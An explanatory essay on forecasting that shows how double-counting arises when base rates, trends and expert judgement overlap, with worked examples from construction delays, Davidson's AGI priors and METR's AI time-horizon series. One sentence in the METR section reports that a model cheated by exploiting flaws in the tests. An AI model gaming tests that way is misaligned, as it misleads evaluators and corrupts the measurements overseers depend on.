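# Combining expert judgement, base rates and trends when risk factors overlap

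## Three kinds of evidence and how they come to be counted twice

Forecasters assign probabilities to uncertain events, and for most questions they have three kinds of evidence. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series on the assumption that its pattern will continue. Expert judgement is what people who know the subject think, and forecasters often collect it through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts.

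A forecast that combines expert judgement, base rates and trends uses more evidence than a forecast based on one of them, but the three are seldom independent. Experts have usually seen the statistics, and the trend and the base rate may come from the same records. Risk factors also tend to occur together. A forecaster who treats every piece of evidence as new will usually be overconfident.

Suppose a client in Britain has commissioned an office building and wants to know whether it will finish late. In Glenigan's *UK Industry Performance Report 2018* (2018), 63% of projects completed in 2017 finished on time or early, so the base rate of lateness is 37%. Because this figure comes from finished buildings, this contractor's optimism cannot affect it, but it also includes no information about this contractor or site. The rate depends on what counts as late and whose projects are included. Construction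 Owners' *The hidden crisis in construction*, a trade-press account of an industry analysis of 70,000 schedules, reports that 76% of projects finished after their original baseline date, about twice Glenigan's rate.

A trend adds movement. In the Glenigan series the on-time share for whole projects barely changed between the 2017 and 2018 surveys, but the share for the construction phase alone dropped from 67% to 59%. An average over many past years would hardly register a change that recent. Trends are fragile, though. According to the trade magazine Construction Management, the on-time share for whole projects was 45% in 2014 and 40% in 2015. Anyone who had carried that fall of five points a year forward would have expected about 25% by 2018, the year in which Glenigan reported 63%. (Two points make a poor trend, of course.)

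The site manager knows that the steel is six weeks away and that the client keeps changing the plans, details that no industry survey contains. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review of research on combining expert forecasts, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) note that people can draw on similar experiences and unstructured information when data are sparse, while statistical models typically do better when data are plentiful and well structured. The manager probably doesn't know how often other managers with equally good reasons for confidence turned out to be wrong.

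### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

Combining these sources is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 37% chance of lateness gives odds of 37 to 63, or 0.59. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

New evidence acts on odds by multiplication. This is Bayes' rule in odds form:

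$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds of an event before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so a positive result multiplies the odds of sickness by 3, from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%.

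Suppose the groundworks at the building site are behind schedule in week six, and that this happens on 60% of projects that end late and 20% of those that finish on time (these percentages are invented). The likelihood ratio is again 3, so the odds of lateness rise from 0.59 to 1.76, and the probability from 37% to 64%.

Forecasters often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. Even odds have a log-odds of zero. With natural logarithms, odds of 0.59 become −0.53 and a likelihood ratio of 3 becomes +1.10. The sum is +0.57, which converts back to 64%. A ratio of 3 adds 1.10 whatever the starting probability, moving a forecaster from 50% to 75% or from 1% to about 3%. Counting that evidence twice adds 2.20 instead.

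### When likelihood ratios may be multiplied

Now the architect also says that the job is slipping. Suppose architects, too, give this warning on 60% of late projects and 20% of punctual ones. Multiplying the odds by 3 again raises them to 5.29, and the probability to 84%. Whether that is right depends on where the architect's worry came from. The table shows how many of 100 late projects and 100 punctual ones would get both warnings.

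| Origin of the architect's warning | Both warnings, 100 late projects | Both warnings, 100 punctual projects | Likelihood ratio of the pair | Probability of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own inspection | 36 | 4 | 9 | 84% |
| Partly the site manager's report | 45 | 8 | 5.6 | 77% |
| Only the site manager's report | 60 | 20 | 3 | 64% |

When the architect makes her own inspection, the two warnings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the project ends late, one warning does not change the probability of the other. She also warns about 36 (60%) of the 60 late projects with bad groundworks, and about 4 (20%) of the 20 punctual ones. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore (0.6 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.2), or 3 × 3. Conditional independence guarantees that the ratio splits this way, which justifies multiplying the separate ratios. If the architect has only repeated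 the site report, her warning adds no evidence and should have a ratio of 1.

Partial sharing falls in between, and there the forecaster needs a joint likelihood ratio for the two warnings. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), a paper on merging conflicting data sources, measures how far off plain multiplication is by dividing the actual joint probability by the product of the separate ones, once for true cases and once for false ones. Both results equal 1 under independence. In the middle row of the table, the factor is 45/36 = 1.25 for late projects and 8/4 = 2 for punctual ones. Sharing a report has increased joint false alarms by a larger factor than joint correct warnings, so the pair's likelihood ratio is below 9.

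Multiplying can be correct even when two warnings are correlated. Correlation measures how far two things rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. In the first row of the table, each warning occurs in 80 of the 200 projects, or 40%. If the warnings were unrelated, they would occur together in 32 projects, but they do so in 40, which gives a correlation of about 0.17. Multiplying is still correct here, because the warnings agree only to the extent that both track how the project will end. Correlation causes errors when it remains within the late projects or within the punctual ones. Multiplying regardless is known as the naive Bayes assumption, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* advises readers to be aware of whether they are making it.

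### Where double-counting enters

Double-counting means letting the same evidence move an estimate more than once. It can enter at four places.

Double counting happens between experts who have read the same material, as when three surveyors warn of delay after reading one soil report and the client counts three warnings. Any rule for pooling several people's probabilities into one has to account for this. Knowing that the experts share a source is not enough to determine how much to discount their judgements. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) considers financial consultants who work from the same dataset and shows that a shared source is, by itself, compatible with any pattern of correlation between their recommendations.

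Evidence is counted twice between sources when experts already know the base rate and the trend. For example, a site manager starts from the industry's record to reach his estimate, and the client then adjusts that estimate towards the same record. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in a physician who combines her own reading of some test results with an AI recommendation that already takes them into account. In the paper's mathematical model, advice from an AI system of modest ability can make the physician's decisions worse than they would be without it if the system's information partly overlaps with hers.

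Double-counting can understate a risk as well as exaggerate it, and the error can be large when the shared base rate is low. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, imagine a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two conditionally independent tests. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait; of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. For a baby who is positive on both, multiplying the two odds gives 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, or a probability of 37%. But each of those odds already includes the 1% base rate, so this answer counts the rarity of the trait twice. Dividing by the prior odds of 1:99 once corrects this and gives odds of 57.75, or a probability of 98.3%.

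The third place where double counting can occur is between correlated risk factors in one estimate. For instance, a checklist might raise the odds of delay for an inexperienced contractor and raise them again for a very low bid, although inexperienced contractors tend to bid low. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates a probability of consciousness from many indicators, acknowledges this problem. The model treats indicators as conditionally independent even though many of them reflect capabilities with a common cause. The paper argues that the way the indicators are grouped limits the resulting error, and that specifying the correlations would add parameters and increase the risk of overfitting, meaning that the model fits noise. That trade-off is reasonable, but the size of the remaining error is unknown.

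Finally, adding the probabilities of overlapping risks counts the overlap twice. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of delay from storms, a 15% chance of delay from flooding, and a 10% chance of delay from both. The chance of delay from at least one is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25%, not the 35% given by adding the first two figures.

### How people handle shared and separate evidence

People make these mistakes even when they have been told what the sources share. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each generated an unbiased guess. One group saw all four guesses, while the other saw A's guess and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. The instructions explained this in detail, and participants had to pass a quiz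 on it before starting.

In one round the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw A's guess of 12, followed by its average with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those four numbers gives 9.88, because A's guess then carries five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Recovering the original guesses takes only school arithmetic, yet the second group's median answer was 9.1, against 8 in the other group. The groups differed significantly in the direction of double-counting in nine rounds out of ten, and tripling the stakes did not help. The true number in this round was 10, so the double-counters came closer by luck. Their error makes beliefs swing too far with the shared source, but does not push them up or down on average.

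Most participants either corrected for the overlap almost fully or hardly at all. The error almost disappeared when there were two computers and a single average, and the vast majority also answered correctly when they worked through both arrangements in the same session. People seem to have trouble mostly with noticing the overlap, and less with the calculation. This is fairly encouraging for forecasters, although they seldom have a diagram showing how information passed between real experts.

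The opposite error is to discount separate evidence as if it were shared. If the architect did make her own inspection, but the client assumes she only talked to the site manager, he will stay at 64% when the evidence supports 84%. Piccione and Rubinstein put their newborn question to students, describing the base rate only as "a very small proportion". Any base rate up to 5% implies an answer of at least 91%, and 3% of the 93 respondents gave an answer that high. Another 20% averaged the two test figures to reach 45%, and 14% answered 70%, as though test B had added nothing to test A.

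Averaging was a common fallback in both experiments. It gives too much weight to a source that recurs in several messages and too little to separate signals that point the same way. In their own laboratory experiments, Hossain and Okui (2024, *Belief formation under signal correlation*) also found that people overvalued strongly correlated signals and undervalued weakly correlated ones. A general rule to distrust agreement would therefore correct the first error but worsen the second.

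The Brier score is the usual measure of how much such mistakes reduce accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the architect had only read the site report, so that 64% of projects with this pair of warnings end late. A client who answers 64% each time will score about 0.23 on average. One who counts the report twice and answers 84% will score about 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50%.

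## Turning past cases into a base rate

The client with the office building could take a base rate of lateness from a published survey, but for many questions nobody has published one. The forecaster then has to decide which past cases to count, and what to do when there are few or none.

### The inside and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are details of the case, while the sales of other novels provide a base rate. Later writers call it the inside view when a forecaster reasons from the details of the case, and the outside view when the forecaster asks how such cases usually turn out.

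People rely mainly on the inside view, even when they know little about the case. In planning, this tends to produce optimism, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten such possible disturbances, all independent and each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time may overlook this because each risk is small.

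*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need between 18 and 30 months. A colleague asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known the base rate but had not used it in his first estimate, so a client can't assume that an expert's number already includes it.

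Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of completed projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg compared the forecast and actual construction costs of transport projects. He and the consultancy Cowi calculated for the UK Department for Transport how much planners should add to a budget to have a given chance of staying within it.

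| Project type | Average overrun | Standard deviation (points) | Addition for a 50% chance | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

A forecaster who keeps only the average overrun loses information about how projects are spread around it. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, is large here. In every row the addition for an even chance is below the average overrun, presumably because a few very expensive projects pull the average up.

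In October 2004 the consultants Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The reference class implied that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup warned that even these figures were probably low, because the project was still at an early stage. The trams opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. Costs should exceed an 80% forecast one time in five, so one overrun cannot refute it, but this one was very large. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent but is more accurate for most projects.

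In the last step of the procedure in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the planner uses the inside view to judge whether the project is riskier or safer than its class. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. A planner can double-count at this step. If he raises the rail figure because the tram will run through crowded streets, and most projects in the class did too, he has counted that risk twice.

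### Rates from very few events

Flyvbjerg had 172 completed road projects, but a forecaster estimating the yearly probability of a rare accident might have only 20 years of records, with an accident in one of them. The raw frequency is then 5%. If there had been no accident, the raw frequency would be zero, and a forecaster who used that as the probability would clearly be overconfident.

The usual remedy is to start with a prior distribution over the unknown yearly probability $p$, describing what values seem plausible before the record is considered. A beta distribution is convenient because its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that the forecaster chooses. The probability of a record with $k$ accident years out of $n$ is proportional to $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the result is another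 beta distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+n-k$ in place of $b$. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, which gives

$$\text{estimate for next year} = \frac{k+a}{n+a+b}$$

The prior therefore works like adding $a$ imaginary accident years and $b$ imaginary quiet ones to the record. Laplace's rule of succession sets both to 1, which makes every value of $p$ equally plausible at the start, and gives an estimate of 2/22 = 9.1%. The Jeffreys prior sets both to one half, which favours values near 0 and 1, and gives an estimate of 1.5/21 = 7.1%. These are only two of the options, and Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) describe a vast literature on default priors. With a single event on record, the choice of default prior affects the estimate about as much as the data do.

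More data of the kind a forecaster could realistically expect would not reduce the uncertainty about $p$ much. The last column of this table gives the range that contains the middle 90% of the probability for $p$, starting from Laplace's prior.

| Record | Raw frequency | Laplace | Jeffreys | 90% range for $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 20 years | 5.0% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 2% to 21% |
| Another event in year 21 | 9.5% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 4% to 26% |
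| Ten more quiet years instead | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 1% to 14% |

Any rate between 4% and 14% a year lies inside all three ranges. Likelihood ratios show why the ranges overlap so much. A new event is twice as probable at a true rate of 10% as at 5%, a ratio of 2 in favour of the higher rate. Ten years without an event have a probability of 60% at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one, a ratio of 1.7 in favour of the lower rate. The late groundworks at the building site had a ratio of 3, so they were stronger evidence than ten years without an event.

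In a forecast over several years, all the years share the same unknown $p$, so each year without an accident lowers the estimate for the next. The chance of ten years without an accident is therefore 20/22 × 21/23 × … × 29/31, or 45%, and the chance of at least one accident is 55%. Treating 9.1% as a known yearly rate would overstate the chance of at least one accident as 61%.

### Choosing and combining reference classes

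All this assumes that the forecaster knows which cases to count. Every case belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. In 1876, the logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, whose chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether we look at Englishmen of fifty or at people with consumption. This is called the reference class problem, and it is why the two published rates of lateness for building projects were so far apart.

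Kahneman and Tversky described choosing which past cases to use as a trade-off. For a new novel, there is plenty of sales data on all hardcover novels, but they are too varied for a close comparison. The author's own books are the natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to include sales like those the new novel will have. Kahneman and Tversky suggested books on the same topic as a compromise. There is no formula for this choice, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes it as "both art and science".

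Forecasters often respond by averaging the base rates of several classes. In a university course on forecasting, one question was whether the memoir *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a certain week. The book had ranked first the week before and seventh the week before that. One of the course staff copied out six weeks of rankings and found four classes that the book belonged to.

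| Class of books | Cases | In the top 3 a week later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Top 1 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Top 3, and top 8 the week before | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Top 1, and top 8 the week before | 2 | 1 | 50% |

A plain average of the four shares is 32%. The table contains only 15 distinct cases, although its rows add up to 26, because the narrower classes lie inside the "top 3" class. The two cases in the bottom row appear in every row and together get 51% of the weight in the average, while a case that appears only in the top row gets less than 2%. Enke and Zimmermann's participants made the same double-counting mistake when one computer's guess recurred in several averages.

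The course's own calculation corrected each share for a guessed bias, then weighted it by the inverse of its variance. The variance reflected both how loosely the class resembled the case and how noisy a share based on so few books must be. This gave 34%. The formula assumes that the classes err independently, but the forecaster judged the "top 1" class largely redundant, so he or she reduced its weight by hand and arrived at 36%. A colleague ignored the arithmetic and put the probability well above 50%, because memoirs tend to stay in the top three and this one had been unusually popular. The book did stay in the top three.

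Partial pooling, or shrinkage, deals with the overlap more systematically. It moves the rate in a narrow class toward the rate among related cases, and moves it further when the narrow class is small. To avoid counting anything twice, we first separate the groups. One of the five books at number 1 stayed in the top three, and so did four of the ten books at numbers 2 and 3. If each book in the second group counts as a fraction $w$ of a case, the estimate for a number 1 book is

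$$\frac{1+4w}{5+10w}$$

The estimate is 20% if $w$ is 0, which leaves out the other ten books, 33% if $w$ is 1, which counts all 15 equally, and 30% if $w$ is one half. This is the beta formula again, with real books from a neighbouring class in place of imaginary cases, and each book is counted only once. If there had been 500 books at number 1, the other ten would barely affect the estimate.

The hard part is choosing $w$. With many classes, a statistician can estimate it from how much their rates differ, since similar rates justify more pooling. With two classes and 15 books, the forecaster has to use judgement. Common sense is also needed, because the counts don't reflect that a book at number 1 should be harder to push out of the top three than a book at number 3. The number 1 book's lower rate here is almost certainly noise, so the course's forecaster treated 33% as a floor.

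### Events that have never happened

An unprecedented event has no past occurrences to pool. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) proposed a way to get a starting probability for one such event, the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the conventional starting date of AI research, and who learns each year how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

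Laplace's rule is the obvious first attempt. With 64 failed years by 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given a forecaster in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, rising to 99% with one-month trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials. Gelman (2015) has complained that probabilities derived from noninformative priors tend to be too strong, and this seems a clear example.

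Davidson kept the beta distribution but chose its parameters differently. His main input is the first-trial probability, $a/(a+b)$, which is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. With $a$ at 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, $b$ is 299. After 64 years of failure, the estimated chance of success is 1/364 in the next year and 16/379, or 4.2%, within the next 16 years.

The 1/300 came from four reference classes. Davidson listed 11 successful efforts by scientific fields to build ambitious technologies, with a median duration of 75 years. After allowing for the failures such lists leave out, he took 1/300 from this class as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He drew an upper bound of 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transform work and society. Fields were pursuing many transformative technologies in 2020 and few would arrive within a decade, so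 he inferred a chance of at most 1/100 from that class. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, but he thought them the least informative comparison. He combined the classes informally into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, calling all four arguments fairly weak. Some of the classes probably share cases, since a successful ambitious technology may also have transformed society.

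He then replaced the calendar year with two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power (compute) used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials.

| One trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
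|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson used a mixture, a weighted average of several probability distributions. He gave each trial definition an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can never be built 10%, then reduced the weight of any definition under which the failures up to 2020 were improbable. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

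Past failures lower a small starting probability only slightly. A forecaster who starts at 1/1000 moves to 1/1064 after 64 failures. Anyone who gave AGI by 2036 a probability of around 1% was therefore relying mostly on a belief about its difficulty that they could have held in 1956.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a post explaining the model, objects that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the result useless. Davidson agrees that research is not literally a series of trials with a constant chance of success, but replies that the model amounts to a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that the inputs affect the answer more than the trials do. He also simulated a version in which several steps must succeed in order. After about 50 years, its yearly probabilities were within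 a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both gave the same chance of success in the first century and that nobody knew how many steps remained. I think this only partly answers the reader's objection. A first-trial probability of 1/300 can be restated as an even chance of success within 299 years, which makes sense without a first trial but is no easier to justify.

An academic who reviewed the report disliked expressing such deep uncertainty as a single probability, because a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%. The reviewer acknowledged that the mixture of priors partly addresses this objection. New evidence should change a forecaster's estimate more for the coin of unknown bias than for the fair one. In Davidson's model, $a$ controls how much the estimate changes, and a smaller value makes it fall faster with each failure. Halving $a$ to 0.5 lowers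 the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

A more serious limitation is that the model ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which many people would consider the most important evidence available. Davidson replies that he meant to provide a prior, which forecasters should then update. As a simple correction for anyone sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away, he calculated that ruling it out before the end of 2025 would reduce the 2036 estimate from 8% to 4.6%. That calculation would count five years of rapid progress that stopped short of AGI only as failure.

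Davidson did not test the method on past cases either. He proposed taking a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the method's probabilities would have matched how often such technologies arrived.

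## Turning a trend into a probability

Davidson's prior left out how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving. A measured trend supplies that information, but extending it gives only a projected date for crossing a threshold. To estimate the probability of crossing by a given date, a forecaster also has to account for the ways the projection could be wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a series that many AI forecasts rely on, including the AI Futures Project's model. It gives each AI model a suite of mostly software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it should complete half the time. In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) sets out the curve behind this number, which can be written as

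$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR (2026) lists its horizon as 320 minutes in a table published in January. Suppose that when Claude Opus 4.5 was released, a forecaster wanted to know whether some model would reach ten times that horizon, about 53 hours, within a year.

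### From a series to a date

The forecaster first has to choose between a linear and a logarithmic scale. The best horizon in METR's table rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 320 minutes nine months later, an average increase of about 29 minutes a month. If it kept growing by that amount each month, it would take more than eight more years to reach 53 hours. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, a straight line through the same two points means a doubling every 113 days, and the horizon would reach 53 hours in about one year.

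METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports using the logarithmic scale. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve, which is a straight line on that scale, fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But an S-shaped curve also looks almost exponential early on, before it levels off, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown. Log-odds are usually the better scale for a percentage score because it cannot pass 100%.

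A tenfold rise takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ doublings, and how long that takes depends heavily on which years the forecaster fits the trend line to.

| Data used | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | Doublings expected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 296 days | 4.10 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 435 days | 2.79 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 653 days | 1.86 |

### From a date to a probability

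Measured horizons do not fall exactly on a line. The seven models with new estimates in METR's January table typically lie about 0.6 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.5, from a line with the 131-day slope. If this scatter follows a normal distribution, the chance that the series is above the threshold after $D$ days, with a doubling time of $T$ days, is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{D/T - 3.32}{0.6}\right)$$

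where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With 365 days and a doubling time of 131, the line falls 0.54 of a doubling short, which is 0.89 standard deviations, so the chance is 19%. The line alone would have given a flat no. (The question asks whether any model will have crossed, and one unusually good release is enough, so the true figure is a little higher.)

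The slope is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, or from 3.4 to 2.3 doublings a year. If this is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 0.29 doublings. Treating the slope error and the scatter as independent, the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.67 doublings, which raises the probability to 21%. The slope error adds little here because the deadline is close. Over three years it would grow to 0.88 doublings and exceed the scatter, which stays the same.

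The choice of period matters far more. With the same total spread, the three doubling times in the table give probabilities of 88%, 21% and 1%. A forecaster who weights them 40%, 40% and 20% gets a combined probability of 44%. These weights are invented; real ones should reflect how likely the coming year is to resemble each period. Averaging the three slopes instead would count the models released since 2024 three times, like the two books that appeared in every row of the bestseller table.

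Finally, the forecaster allows for a break in the trend. One accepted break in about seven years of data gives a yearly chance of 19% with the Jeffreys prior and 22% with Laplace's. Suppose that the chance is 20%, that a slowdown would prevent the tenfold rise, and that an acceleration would guarantee it.

| What the forecast includes | Chance of a tenfold rise within a year |
|---|---|
| The 131-day line alone | 0% |
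| Scatter around the line | 19% |
| Uncertainty about its slope | 21% |
| The other two periods | 44% |
| A 20% chance of a break, equally likely in either direction | 45% |

The last figure would be 35% if every break were a slowdown and 55% if every break were an acceleration. A forecaster can easily count the slowdown twice at this step, by giving weight to the 196.5-day line, which already represents a return to slower growth, and then adding a separate chance of the same slowdown.

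### How well METR can measure the horizon

An earlier tenfold rise provides a rough check on the three lines. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025, they would have reached ten hours in December 2025, May 2026 and December 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between the first two dates.

Even that crossing is uncertain. Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the March post, either of two changes to the analysis would put Opus 4.6 below ten hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and allowing for errors in the human times cut it to about 7 hours 38 minutes, though with great uncertainty.

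The same post describes an error METR had just corrected. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate, so the 320 minutes in the January table may be somewhat high.

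Estimates of the slope have been steadier, but they have also changed. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days until January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. akimakimov, who keeps an online journal of AI progress, recorded 122.6 days on 20 February, before the correction. Poleg gives about 129 days with data up to April.

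ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than five months of growth at 131 days per doubling. A forecast that the horizon will grow tenfold is therefore safer than one that it will reach 53 hours, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the resulting bias would not cancel, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

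METR could not have settled the 53-hour question with this suite anyway. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR used estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

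METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

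### Why several trends may amount to one

A forecaster who doubts a single series may look for others that point to the same date. These add less evidence than independent series would, because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most.

Principal component analysis measures how closely models' scores on different benchmarks move together. Its first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that this component explained nearly 80% of the variance between publicly available language models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI found a similar general component, along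 with a smaller one that mainly set Anthropic's Claude models apart from the rest.

A large first component does not quite prove that the trends are duplicates, because any two series that rise over time will be correlated, even if unrelated events push them off their trend lines. The forecaster needs to know whether the series tend to fall below their trend lines together. That is likely here, because they have common causes. Larger budgets for computing power and better training methods raise scores on most tests at once, and a cut in spending would probably slow progress on all of them.

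Epoch AI uses this common factor to merge many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits the equation

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three together. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because models that took both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two on a single scale. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. But METR gets its difficulties from human completion times, while Epoch AI infers them from the models' scores.

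A forecaster who became more confident in METR's trend because the index matches it would be counting much of the same evidence twice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year then implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. (METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%.) But the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample, so it was bound to give an answer close to METR's.

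### When the pattern breaks

The accepted break in these series came in 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that several capability metrics, including the ECI, clearly accelerated around that time. It also cautioned that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. Progress may have sped up more in programming and mathematics than in other kinds of work, because computers can check the answers automatically. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

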